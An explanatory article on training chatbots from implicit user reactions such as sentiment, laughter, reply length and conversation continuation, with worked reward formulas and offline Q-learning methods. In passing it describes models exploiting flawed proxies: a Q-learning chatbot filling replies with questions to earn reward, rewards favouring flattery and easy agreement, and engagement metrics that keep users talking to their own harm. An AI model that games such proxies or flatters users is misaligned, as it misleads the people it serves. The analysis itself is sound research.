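# Training dialogue models from implicit user signals: methods, evidence and the risks of optimising engagement

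## Ratings people are asked for and reactions they give anyway

A dialogue model is the program in a chatbot that takes the conversation so far and produces the next reply. Developers usually train it on a large body of text so that its sentences are plausible, then adjust it so that people find its replies better. The adjustment requires a record of which replies people prefer. To get one, companies pay annotators to score replies or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each message. Researchers have also tried to train on what users do unprompted. Users sound pleased or annoyed, write more or less, laugh, rephrase a question, or leave the conversation.

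*Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Shi and Yu, 2018) includes a test run of a system that looks up bus times. The system asks a simulated passenger for a travel time, gets an answer, and asks again. The simulated passenger replies, "You already knew that!" An annotator reading the transcript afterwards might rate the second question one out of five. A similar complaint from a real passenger carries much the same information, costs nothing to collect, and comes from the person who experienced the mistake. But it has no number attached, so somebody has to decide that it counts as displeasure, and how much.

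### Judgements and reactions

Much of the work on this problem uses reinforcement learning, which treats a conversation as a series of choices. The *policy* is the rule for choosing the model's next word or reply, given the conversation so far. The *reward* is the number that the learning algorithm is designed to maximise. For the bus system, a developer could write the reward by hand (plus twenty if the passenger gets an answer, minus one for every further question) or compute it from what the passenger says back. Either way, if the reward omits something passengers care about, the basic method does not correct the omission.

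An *explicit rating* is a judgement that a user or an annotator gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a score on a scale. An *implicit signal* is a feature of a user's behaviour, such as the sentiment or length of a reply, that a developer reads as a judgement although nobody asked the user for one. Some implicit signals are *engagement measures*, which track how much people use a system, such as messages per conversation or time spent. All of these are *proxies*, measurable quantities that developers optimise in place of what they want but cannot measure directly. Even explicit ratings are proxies, because a user can give five stars to a wrong answer.

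Feedback is explicit when the user means to judge the reply, and implicit when they act for another reason. A thumbs-up is explicit, even though pressing it is optional. Pressing "regenerate" is implicit because the user wants another version, perhaps because the first was bad or perhaps out of curiosity. Leaving is also implicit, and harder to interpret, since people leave both when they are fed up and when they have what they came for. Button presses can be implicit feedback in phone systems too. Shi and Yu treat it as a possible sign of displeasure when callers answer yes-or-no questions by pressing a button instead of speaking, reasoning that callers do this when the speech recogniser keeps failing.

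Some reactions are hard to classify because they are also sincere judgements, such as "Thanks, that fixed the build error". Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) class this remark, which comes from the logs used in *Reading Between the Lines*, as implicit feedback. That seems right, because the user writes it to the chatbot as part of the conversation and a developer still has to turn it into a score.

### Why developers want the reactions

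Explicit ratings are rare. Nam and her co-authors studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 turns. Every response had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but developers used them on only roughly 200 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers then used a language model to grade the sentiment of every message that followed a response. It graded about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive, giving a usable signal on about thirteen times as many turns as the buttons did.

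Two hundred clicks is a small sample, and there is little reason to expect it to be a fair one. Users who stop work to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down have some motive for doing so, and users without one are missing from the ratings. Using paid annotators avoids this problem, but Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* that conversations written by paid workers are expensive to collect in quantity and often differ from the ones a chatbot has once it is in use.

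Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT (2019) made the same complaint in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, writing that asking people to press a button or file a report "does not scale". In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), from the same group, called manual rating "unnatural and cumbersome" and reported that their own users voted too rarely to give a good training signal, even though they had been told to vote on replies.

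The user's next message also gives information about their satisfaction that the chatbot's reply alone does not. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier that saw only the conversation and the chatbot's reply could tell satisfied from dissatisfied users with about 75% accuracy, on a measure that weights both groups equally. Adding the user's next message raised accuracy to about 95%. The gain was much smaller on conversations from a public deployment, where a related score rose from about 65 to 71 out of 100. Users there did not have to write anything about a bad reply, and the classifier had not been trained on that data. The smaller gain is probably closer to what a developer can expect, because ordinary users often move on from a bad answer without commenting on it.

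However, users do not intend these reactions as judgements. Nam and her co-authors' first attempt often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they added a step to separate the developer's own words from the log output. Even then, the automatic label agreed with human readers in only 75% of the turns they checked. Even a correct label shows only how the user felt. As they note, a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer she does not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle error. Other reactions are just as ambiguous. Callers to the bus line often interrupted the system, and Shi and Yu found this the most useful of their conversational cues for detecting annoyance, but they also observe that regular callers tend to cut off long prompts.

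Implicit signals can also be sparse. The MIT group describes them as dense, which is true of signals like message length, since every message has a length. But in the Google logs, the method detected no sentiment in more than nine in ten turns, either because the message was neutral or because it opened the conversation and had no response to react to.

### Learning live and learning from a log

After choosing a signal, a developer must decide when the model learns from it. In online learning, the model changes while people are using it. A user reacts to a reply, the algorithm adjusts the policy, and the next user talks to a slightly different model. The model can therefore try new behaviour, and the developer can see how people react. In offline learning, the developer first collects a fixed log of conversations and then trains the model on it with no users present. *Offline reinforcement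 learning* trains a policy from such a log, without trying new behaviour during training.

Many systems fall in between. Hancock and his co-authors collected feedback, retrained their chatbot and then collected more. Collecting 40,000 pieces of feedback in two rounds helped slightly more than collecting the same number all at once (by 0.4 percentage points on their accuracy measure), presumably because the second batch addressed mistakes the retrained model was still making.

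The MIT group trained offline for two reasons. The first was that conversations with people are slow and expensive to collect, so it helps to reuse old ones, even those that people held with quite different models. Developers can also rescore the same logged conversations for a different signal, such as sentiment instead of laughter. The second reason was safety. Jaques and colleagues wanted to test a policy before any member of the public used it, "lest it learn inappropriate behaviors", and they cite a newspaper report on Microsoft's Tay for this danger.

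In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot meant to sound like a young American, on Twitter. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within hours the account was repeating racist messages from users and then producing its own (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Microsoft withdrew it within a day. By that Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

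The Tay case is weaker evidence about online learning than its fame suggests. Neowin noted at the time that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had said, and that some of the worst tweets came about this way. A chatbot with a repeat command would have produced those tweets even if its policy had never changed. Tay does illustrate the harm of letting the public discover a system's behaviour before its makers do. Offline training leaves room for a test between training and release, but it does not clean the data, and the MIT group still had to strip profanities from its log before training on it.

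### Four precedents

Microsoft had launched Tay partly because of the success of XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot it released in 2014 as a companion for casual and emotional conversation. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measure XiaoIce's success by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges before a user stops, and say explicitly that they optimise the system for this measure. XiaoIce's average was 23.

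XiaoIce's developers also saw that the turn count could mislead. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong the current conversation, while a skill that helps users finish a task tends to shorten it. They therefore averaged the count over millions of users and one to six months, reasoning that people do not return to a chatbot that bores them. This should expose tactics that drive users away, but not those that keep users coming back to their own harm. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that the longest single session in China ran to 7,151 turns and more than 29 hours, and presents such sessions, together with the high average, as a demonstration of XiaoIce's value in users' daily lives. A session that long could also be a reason to worry about the user.

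The ordinary reward for Shi and Yu's bus system already discouraged long conversations by subtracting one point for every extra turn. They added a penalty for the passenger's displeasure, which a classifier estimated from interruptions, button presses, repeated questions and requests to start over. Asking for the same thing twice could now lose the system four points instead of one. The share of conversations in which the system completed its task rose from 92.4% to 94.3%, and conversations got shorter.

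Task completion is a better measure than sentiment, because an annoyed passenger who gets the right timetable has still been served. But the passengers were simulated, and one variant reached 93.8% completion even though it used a real caller's reaction from a comparable moment for only 36% of turns and drew a reaction at random for the rest. Perhaps much of this result came from a larger penalty per turn, whatever its source.

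Hancock and his co-authors, most of them at Facebook, trained a classifier to estimate from replies such as "What are you talking about?" whether the user was satisfied. If so, the user's own message became an example for the chatbot to imitate; if not, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said. The system therefore used both spontaneous reactions and feedback given on request. The classifier itself had learned from explicit ratings, so the method still needed them, but only a small number at the start (a thousand scored examples in the main experiments).

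The additional examples raised the chatbot's accuracy at picking the right reply out of twenty from 44.7% to 46.3% with the largest training set, and from 30.3% to 39.7% with a training set of 20,000 examples. Picking the reply that another person actually wrote is a different task from holding a conversation that people enjoy. When the researchers instead had the chatbot imitate those of its own replies that the classifier judged satisfying, accuracy with the 20,000-example training set fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Imitating all of its replies, without filtering, lowered accuracy even further.

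Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *HappyBot*, came closest to training a model to put users in a good mood. They trained one model to predict the sentiment of the user's next message from the conversation and a candidate reply, then used that prediction as the reward for a second model, which wrote the replies. When a speaker said he had frozen in front of a roller coaster, the model without this training replied "That sounds so fun!", while the trained model replied with a guess that he had been scared.

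Crowdworkers rated the replies in 50 conversations for empathy on a scale of 1 to 5. The model trained on predicted user reactions scored 3.33, against 3.01 for the model without this training. A third model, rewarded for sounding cheerful itself, scored 3.18, so predicting the user's reaction had some benefit. However, the predictor was right only about 71% of the time, and no users reacted to the replies themselves, since the crowdworkers were rating other people's conversations.

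XiaoIce had a very large number of real users, but its makers judged it by the same count they were trying to raise. The other studies used measures separate from the training signal, but did not apply them to live conversations. Hancock and his co-authors collected feedback from their chatbot's conversations with crowdworkers, yet scored the resulting model on stored dialogues between people. The MIT experiments of 2019 and 2020 combined live users with a separate measure. Models were trained on logged reactions from real people, and new people then talked to the models and rated them. This makes it possible to check whether a model whose users write longer or happier replies is also holding better conversations.

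## How a user's reply becomes a reward

To turn a reaction into a reward, a developer has to choose which feature of the user's behaviour to count, how to score it, and which of the chatbot's replies to credit or blame. The MIT group made these choices for both its 2019 and 2020 papers, and the two rewards were quite different.

### Sentiment, by way of emojis

The group scored sentiment with DeepMoji, a neural network that predicts which emoji belongs with a piece of text. Felbo, Mislove and colleagues trained it on 1,246 million English tweets that each contained at least one of 64 common emojis (*Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment*, 2017). The writers' own emojis served as labels, so nobody had to label the tweets by hand.

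DeepMoji's top guess was right 17.0% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each emoji, and the right emoji was among its top five guesses 43.8% of the time. Random guessing would score 1.6% and 7.8%. The errors matter less than they seem to, because several emojis often fit the same sentence, and the MIT group used all 64 probabilities instead of the top guess.

For each message, DeepMoji outputs 64 probabilities, p₁ to p₆₄, which add up to one. Jaques and colleagues gave each emoji a weight w, higher for happy emojis and lower for unhappy ones, and calculated:

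sentiment = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₄p₆₄

For example, if DeepMoji assigns a probability of 0.6 to emojis weighted +1, 0.3 to emojis weighted 0, and 0.1 to emojis weighted −1, the message scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

The researchers set the weights by hand after watching how DeepMoji handled chat messages, and they give no accuracy figure for the resulting score. Felbo and his co-authors measured DeepMoji's accuracy on sentiment only after training it further on labelled examples. It then sorted tweets into positive and negative with 88% accuracy, and a different set of tweets into three classes with 58% accuracy. The three-class figure is probably the better guide to chat, where many messages are neutral.

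The 2019 reward also included a *sentiment transition*, which depended on whether the user's most positive message came after their most negative one. The group reasoned that a good conversation should leave people happier. As described, the rule doesn't measure the size of the change, so a user who goes from furious to delighted counts the same as one who becomes slightly less bored.

### Laughter, similarity, questions and length

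Most of the other signals require only counting. In 2019 the group measured laughter by counting how often the string "ha" appeared in the user's message, and in 2020 it added other strings such as "lol". Read literally, the 2019 rule would count two laughs in "Thanks, that fixed it". The code probably avoided this, since the group reports that users hardly ever laughed. The group also counted the words in the user's next message, a signal it called *words elicited*.

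To measure similarity, the researchers used a sentence-embedding model, which converts each message into a list of numbers so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward was higher when the chatbot's reply was close in meaning to the user's message. In 2020 they added a simpler measure, word overlap between the two messages. They wanted to keep the chatbot on topic and cited research finding that people get on better when they paraphrase each other and match each other's style. But a chatbot can score well on word overlap by repeating what the user typed.

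The question reward depended only on what the model said, not on how the user responded. The model's reply earned 0.5 if it contained "how", "what", "where", "why", "when" or "who", and another 0.5 if it contained a question mark, so "I know how you feel" would earn 0.5.

The formula for conversation length needs a closer look. If a conversation has N turns, the nth reply earns

γ^(N−n) · N

for every n below N. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward for replies further from the end, and the group set it to 0.5. In a conversation of ten turns, the ninth reply earns 0.5 × 10 = 5, the eighth earns 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, the seventh earns 1.25, and the first earns about 0.02.

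These rewards add up to just under 10, so a longer conversation earns more in total, but most of the reward goes to the replies just before the user left. The ninth reply earns 5 if the user leaves after ten turns and about 0.01 if the user stays for twenty. Each extra turn halves the discount factor but less than doubles N, so it lowers the reward for a reply in any given position, which is odd for a method meant to encourage long conversations.

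### Choosing and weighting the signals

In 2020 Jaques and colleagues drew up 30 candidate signals and checked them against the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that some users had given to individual replies. They converted each signal to a z-score (the number of standard deviations above or below its average) to compare signals on different scales. They compared the average scores of upvoted, downvoted and unrated replies, and kept signals that were higher for the upvoted ones.

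Conversation length was no higher for upvoted replies, perhaps partly because of how the formula distributes the reward. Specificity, a measure of how rare the words in a message are, did not track the votes either. Of the signals taken from the user's text, the paper names only sentiment and laughter as tracking the votes.

This check was sensible but weak. It relied on the same votes that the group had found too rare to train on, and with 30 candidates, one or two could pass by luck. It is unclear whether the question reward passed, because the main text implies that it did but the appendix lists the chatbot's own laughter in its place.

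The weights changed along with the signals. Those for 2019 are rounded to two decimal places here.

| Signal | Whose text | Weight, 2019 | Weight, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's message | user | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment transition | user | 0.14 | – |
| Laughter | user | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Words elicited | user | 0.15 | – |
| Conversation length | both | 0.12 | – |
| Similarity in meaning | both | 0.14 | 0.15 |
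| Word overlap | both | – | 0.15 |
| Questions | chatbot | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment of the chatbot's reply | chatbot | – | 0.10 |
| Avoiding repeated words within a reply | chatbot | – | 0.15 |
| Avoiding repeated words across the conversation | chatbot | – | 0.15 |

The 2019 reward placed about 70% of its weight on what the user did, counting conversation length because the user decides when to stop. The 2020 reward placed only 20% on user sentiment and laughter, with 30% on similarity between the user's text and the chatbot's, and 50% on properties of the chatbot's own text. If similarity means closeness to the message the chatbot is answering, as the aim of staying on topic suggests, the developer could calculate 80% of the 2020 reward before the user reacted.

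A signal that varies a lot can move the total reward more than its weight suggests, so weights are only a rough guide to influence. Still, the combined 2020 reward mostly reflects the researchers' view of good conversation. The group also built models trained on a single user signal, and these are a cleaner test of whether people's reactions are worth learning from.

The group chose these weights by trying three sets and chatting with the resulting models. It started with equal weights but preferred the models when repetition and similarity counted slightly more.

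### Yes-or-no labels

Researchers with larger logs have used simpler rules. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, worked with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public, and the users' replies to them. They labelled each chatbot message as good (1) or bad (0) according to what the user did next, and tried several rules separately:

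- The user replied at all.
- The user's reply had at least k words, with k set to 5 or 20.
- The reply had positive sentiment and at least five words. (A looser version also accepted neutral sentiment.)
- The reply expressed joy and had at least five words.

Pang and his co-authors added the five-word minimum because their sentiment and emotion classifiers performed poorly on very short messages, and because they took a very short reply as a sign that the user did not want to engage. As a result, "Great, thank you!" gets the same label as an insult.

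Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes two implicit labels for the chatbot's responses. One is based on whether the conversation continued. With the other, a response counts as good unless the user pressed the button to regenerate it. Chai also combined the two, counting a response as good only if the user kept talking and had not regenerated it.

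The continuation label depends on a number K, which the paper defines as how many further messages the user must send for a reply to count as engaging. The printed formula contains a slip. It gives the label 1 to replies 1 to N−K+1 and the label 0 to replies N−K+1 to N, so reply N−K+1 gets both. In Chai's notation N−i user messages follow reply i, so the intended rule is evidently:

- label 1 if i ≤ N−K
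- label 0 if i > N−K

In a conversation of N = 10 replies with K = 2, replies 1 to 8 count as engaging and replies 9 and 10 do not. Both teams wanted longer conversations, but the MIT formula gave the ninth reply the highest reward of the ten.

Chai's log contained 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, along with how many messages the user then sent and whether the user regenerated the reply. The user has not yet reacted when the chatbot is choosing a reply, so Pang's team and Chai each trained a *reward model*, which takes the conversation so far and a candidate reply and estimates the probability that the reply would earn the label 1.

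### One conversation under five signals

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to silence an oven alarm. The chatbot's first reply gives steps for the wrong oven, and the user answers, "Haha great, now the whole kitchen is beeping." Its second reply repeats the same steps, and the user types 27 angry words. In its third, the chatbot asks for the model number, which the user supplies in one word. The fourth gives steps that work, and the user writes, "Thanks, that fixed it." The fifth is a polite goodbye, and the user closes the app, having never pressed the regenerate button.

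The table shows how five of the rules would score these replies, assuming that the sentiment classifier takes the sarcastic message at face value.

| Chatbot's reply | Positive, at least 5 words | At least 20 words | Laughs | At least 2 further messages | Not regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong steps | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Same steps again | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Asks for the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
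| 4. Steps that work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Goodbye | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth reply, which solved the problem, gets the same labels as the goodbye, while the worst advice gets the best labels. "Thanks, that fixed it" is one word short of the sentiment rule's minimum, and the continuation rule marks the fourth reply as a failure because only one user message follows it. The MIT length formula does better here, giving the fourth reply 2.5 and the first about 0.3, but only because the useful reply came near the end. DeepMoji would probably also score the thank-you message well, since the MIT sentiment reward has no minimum length.

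Most conversations will not fool the rules this badly, but each of the mistakes in the table could easily happen in a real log.

### Why the labels go wrong

Users often express feelings about something other than the chatbot. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) built a reward from the stance, sentiment and emotion in users' replies, and note that these can concern either the content of the conversation or the other speaker. Someone describing a funeral will write sad messages however well the chatbot responds. A sentiment reward would favour a reply that changes the subject to something cheerful.

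Sarcasm is hard to detect, even for a model trained to look for it. After Felbo's team trained DeepMoji on labelled posts from debate forums, it scored 0.69 and 0.75 on two sarcasm tests, where 1 is perfect. The MIT sentiment score had no separate step for sarcasm. A sarcastic message may also use cheerful words, so that a reader can recognise the sarcasm only from the earlier conversation. For example, a reader would recognise "Great, now the whole kitchen is beeping" as a complaint only if they knew that the user wanted less beeping.

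Politeness causes a similar error. Many people write "thanks anyway" to a chatbot that has failed them, and some are polite to everyone. A sentiment score therefore partly measures how polite the user usually is, which the chatbot's reply cannot change.

The length of a user's reply is an ambiguous signal because both interest and anger make people write more. Pang and his co-authors acknowledge that a long reply could be "a tirade against previous bot turns", and say they use all their signals only as coarse proxies. A confusing reply from the bot can also lead to a long message, because the user has to explain the question again.

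Treating departure as a bad sign penalises answers that solve the user's problem, because the user may leave once it is solved. This matters less on a companion app, where people come to talk, than for an assistant that people ask for practical help. Even on a companion app, though, people leave for reasons unrelated to the reply. The regeneration label has the opposite weakness, since it counts every reply the user doesn't regenerate as good, including those the user merely puts up with.

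Finally, the rule may attribute a departure to the wrong reply. Annoyance builds up over several turns, and a user may leave after a harmless message because of a bad one three turns earlier. Chai tried treating the last one, two, four or eight replies as the cause of a departure. Two worked best, measured by the length of the resulting conversations. This is a compromise across millions of conversations, and in any one of them the cause could lie elsewhere.

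More data reduces some of the errors in implicit signals. A user may stop replying because their bus has arrived, but this happens after good replies as well as bad ones, so its effect averages out over enough conversations. But if longer user messages earn a higher reward, and angry users reliably write longer messages, more data only makes the reward model better at finding replies that make people angry.

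### How well the signals match what people think

There is little direct evidence on this, but Pang et al. measured how well a classifier could predict each label from the conversation and the chatbot's reply. The test sets had equal numbers of good and bad labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 76% of the time about whether the user's reply would have at least 20 words, and 67% or 68% of the time about joy, positive sentiment and whether the user would reply at all. The team gave up on predicting anger or disgust (about 55%) and the number of messages the user would go on to send (59% at best).

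Much of how users react therefore seems to depend on things that are not in the text so far. Even the 76% may reflect users' habits a good deal, because the classifier's input included the earlier conversation, and people who have been writing long messages tend to keep writing them. None of these figures measures whether a long or joyful reply means the user is satisfied.

The MIT comparison with votes comes closer to answering that question. In it, user sentiment and laughter were higher on average after replies people liked. The signal could still be wrong about many individual replies, and the paper does not report how often it was wrong.

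The same group reported a much stronger result in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019). They had chatbots talk to themselves and scored the conversations on a mixture of measures that included sentiment and coherence. The scores correlated with people's ratings of the chatbots at above 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the study compared whole models, and chatbots wrote all the text that was scored. The result supports using sentiment to rank models, but it doesn't show that a particular user who sounds happy is satisfied.

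The reviewers of that paper also worried about training on such a score. The summary that the NeurIPS machine learning conference (2019) published with the paper calls this "tricky" unless the model is then tested with an evaluation it cannot game.

The evidence for using length as a reward is mostly discouraging. Conversation length did not match users' votes. In the 2019 experiments, users wrote the most to one version of the model but rated another highest, and Jaques and her co-authors concluded that their rewards were "not a perfect proxy for human judgments of quality".

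Chai had the data to test whether continuation labels agree with users' own judgements, because its app asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars and also records whether they keep talking. However, 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, so labelling every reply good would match most of them, and a fair test would have to concentrate on the few bad ratings. Instead of running that test, Irvine and his co-authors used the stars as another training label. When they trained separate reward models on continuation and on regeneration, the continuation model did more to lengthen conversations, while the regeneration model did more to bring users back a month later.

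## Learning from a fixed log of conversations

A reward rule scores replies that a chatbot has already sent, and offline training has to use those scores to learn a policy for new conversations. For its 2020 paper, the MIT group had a log of 45,179 pairs of user message and chatbot reply. Its models wrote replies of up to 30 tokens (units of text, here mostly common words) and chose each token from a vocabulary of 20,000. That vocabulary allows 400 million different two-token replies, so the log is missing almost everything a model could write.

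### Dialogue as a series of choices

Jaques and colleagues apply reinforcement learning at the level of single tokens. The state is the conversation so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, so a ten-token reply takes ten actions. While the chatbot is writing, each new state is the old one with a token added. When the reply ends, the user answers, and that answer determines the reward and becomes part of the next state.

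*Q-learning* estimates a number Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after adding token a to conversation s and choosing well from then on. As in the length formula, a discount γ shrinks more distant rewards. Training runs through the log and moves each estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward at this step, s′ is the conversation that followed, and the maximum runs over all 20,000 tokens a′ that could come next. Suppose a user responds to a joke with delight. The estimate for the joke's last token rises because r is high. On a later pass, the estimate for the preceding token also rises, because one of its continuations now has a high value. Further passes move credit for the user's reaction back through the reply.

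Jaques and colleagues computed the right-hand side with a second network, the *target network*, which follows the main one slowly so that the targets do not jump at every update. At the last token of a reply, they added the user's logged answer to the conversation and took the target network's estimates for the first token of the chatbot's next reply. In principle, this allows a reply to be credited for reactions several turns later.

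In practice, a reply probably got very little credit for later rewards, because the group set the discount factor γ to 0.5. If the discount applies at every token, as the equations imply, the first token of a ten-token reply gets 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, of the reward that arrives after the last one. Rewards from the next turn would hardly count. The code may have credited all the tokens of a reply equally, which would reduce the problem, but even a discount of 0.5 per turn strongly favours immediate rewards.

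### Why the update fails on a fixed log

Q-learning can in principle learn from conversations that other models held, which makes it attractive for a fixed log. But its updates use the maximum estimated value over all 20,000 possible next tokens, including the many that never followed that conversation in the log. The network's values for those tokens are guesses, and nothing in the data corrects them. The resulting mistakes are called *extrapolation error*.

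The errors in these guesses don't cancel out, because taking the maximum favours guesses that are too high. Suppose that all 20,000 tokens are really worth 0 and that each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is then 0, but the largest is about 4, and the update uses the largest. With γ = 0.5, a target that should be 0 becomes 2. Later updates build on that inflated value, so the bias grows to 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. With γ = 0.9, it would approach 36. A real network's errors are less regular, but the bias is still upward.

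A model that learns from live conversations can correct an overestimate, because it sends the overrated reply, the user responds badly, and the estimate falls. Overestimation even helps such a model by leading it to try replies it has little data on. A model trained on a fixed log never sends the reply during training, so the estimate stays high and the finished policy favours the replies for which it has the least evidence.

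The MIT group also tested its algorithms on simple control games, where the true reward is known, so a badly chosen signal cannot explain a bad result. In one game, balancing a pole on a cart, plain Q-learning failed to learn when the log contained only an expert's play. The expert seldom let the pole tip far, so the log had little information about what happens when it does.

The failure was easier to see in dialogue. The model trained by plain Q-learning asked a question in every turn, filled each reply to the 30-token limit, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?". This was partly because the 2019 reward gave credit for question words and question marks regardless of what the user thought of them. But there was also no penalty for writing unnatural English to earn that credit.

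### The parts of Way Off-Policy learning

The group named its remedy *Way Off-Policy learning* because the log came from models quite unlike the one being trained. The method starts with the *prior model*, the language model before any training on user signals. This was a recurrent network with 76.6 million parameters, trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. The Q-network and the target network both started from its weights, so their early estimates already reflected which words go together. Training on the user signals then took about 30 minutes per model on one graphics card, compared with roughly six hours for the prior model.

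Initialising a policy with the prior model's weights does not keep it close to that model. Plain Q-learning started from those weights, but its policy moved away quickly and continued to diverge.

The next part makes the estimates pessimistic. *Dropout* randomly switches off some of a network's units, so repeated passes over the same input give slightly different outputs. Jaques and colleagues ran the target network five times with different units switched off and kept the lowest estimate. A token with estimates of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1 gets 1.9. One with estimates of 0.5, 1.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0 gets 0.5, although its average is higher. The method therefore gives lower values to tokens whose estimates vary widely, and these should tend to be the ones with little data behind them.

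An older method, Clipped Double Q-learning, takes the lower of two separately trained networks' estimates. This uses more memory and computing time, and networks that start from the same prior model are hardly independent. Dropout has the same problem with independence. In the example of 20,000 worthless tokens, taking the minimum of five estimates per token would cut the largest estimate from about 4 to a little over 1 if the errors were independent. But the five dropout passes share most of one network, so they will have many errors in common, and taking the minimum cannot remove an error that appears in all five.

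### The KL penalty

The most important part is a cost for moving away from the prior model. Jaques and colleagues train the policy π to maximise

E[r]/c − KL(π‖p)

where E[r] is the expected reward, p is the prior model, and c sets how much the reward counts. The larger c is, the less it counts; the group used c = 2. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π/p) over the replies the policy writes. It is zero when the policy and the prior model agree, and it becomes large when the policy often writes things the prior model considers very unlikely. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

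For each token, the objective adds ln p(a|s) − ln π(a|s) to the reward. The ln p term favours words that are plausible in context, which are also the words the log is most likely to have evidence about. The −ln π term favours spreading probability over several words, which is meant to stop the model from collapsing into a few stock replies, as dialogue models easily do.

For a single choice there is an exact solution. Write the objective as the sum over options of π(a)·[r(a)/c − ln π(a) + ln p(a)], and require the probabilities to add up to one. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one option to another must gain nothing, so r(a)/c − ln π(a) + ln p(a) must be the same for every option. It follows that

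π(a) = p(a) · exp(r(a)/c) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(a)·exp(r(a)/c) over all the options and makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained policy is the prior model with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

In an example with c = 2, the prior model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to three possible replies, A, B and C, whose estimated rewards are 1, 2 and 4. Before division by Z, the weights are 0.60 × e^0.5 = 0.99 for A, 0.39 × e^1 = 1.06 for B and 0.01 × e^2 = 0.07 for C, so Z is 2.12. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with C's reward wrongly estimated at 10.

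| Reply | Prior probability | Estimated reward | Trained probability | Trained probability if C is estimated at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 46.6% | 28.0% |
| B | 39% | 2 | 49.9% | 30.0% |
| C | 1% | 4 | 3.5% | 42.0% |

A policy that only maximised reward would send C every time in both cases. With the penalty, C stays rare at an estimate of 4, and even an extreme estimate of 10 gives it less than half of the probability. The distance from the prior model rises from 0.05 nats at the lower estimate to 1.28 at the higher one. The penalty protects much more strongly against gibberish, since a reply with a prior probability of one in a million would need an estimated reward of about 29 to be sent half the time.

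But the penalty limits how far the policy follows the reward in the same way whether the reward is right or wrong. If C really is worth 4, it is the best of the three replies, yet the penalty keeps its share at 3.5%. If the wrong estimate of 10 belongs to B instead, which the prior model already writes 39% of the time, B's share rises to 98%. The penalty therefore does little to restrain an overrated reply that sounds ordinary. This matters for user signals because flattery, cheerfulness and easy agreement are all ordinary English. The penalty should prevent the strings of broken questions, but it cannot correct a reward that overrates agreeable replies.

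### The soft update

The penalty also changes the Q-learning update. The group used a version called Ψ-learning, after the Greek letter psi:

Ψ(s, a) ← r/c + ln p(a|s) + γ · ln Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

The logarithm of a sum over all the next tokens replaces the hard maximum, and the policy chooses each token with probability proportional to exp Ψ.

Using the soft value instead of the hard maximum makes the estimates much less sensitive to a single bad guess. Because every Ψ already contains ln p, the sum is a kind of average, weighted by each option's prior probability. In the example with three replies, the soft value is ln Z, or 0.75, while the hard maximum of r/c is 2. When the estimate for C jumps from 4 to 10, the hard maximum jumps from 2 to 5, but the soft value rises only to 1.26. An error about a rare option therefore has much less effect on earlier estimates.

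In 2019 Jaques and colleagues also tried averaging several models to form the prior, weighting each by its quality or by how much of the log it had produced. The log came from more than 40 models, so an average should cover a wider range of normal replies than a single model would.

### Sampling first and choosing afterwards

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed a different safeguard, *Batch Constrained Q-learning*, in 2018. It trains a model of which actions appear in the log, samples several actions from that model, and chooses the one with the highest Q-value. The MIT group adapted this for text by sampling tokens from the prior model instead. To make the comparison fair, they also used the minimum Q-value estimate over dropout passes.

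The adapted method uses the prior model only to draw candidate tokens, which keeps out tokens the prior would never write. The Q-network has no penalty and drifts as it does in plain Q-learning. Eventually its values for sensible tokens become unreliable, and the method uses those values to choose among the tokens it has drawn. The group blamed this drift for the chatbot's replies, which were varied to the point of randomness. People also rated this chatbot below those trained with the KL penalty.

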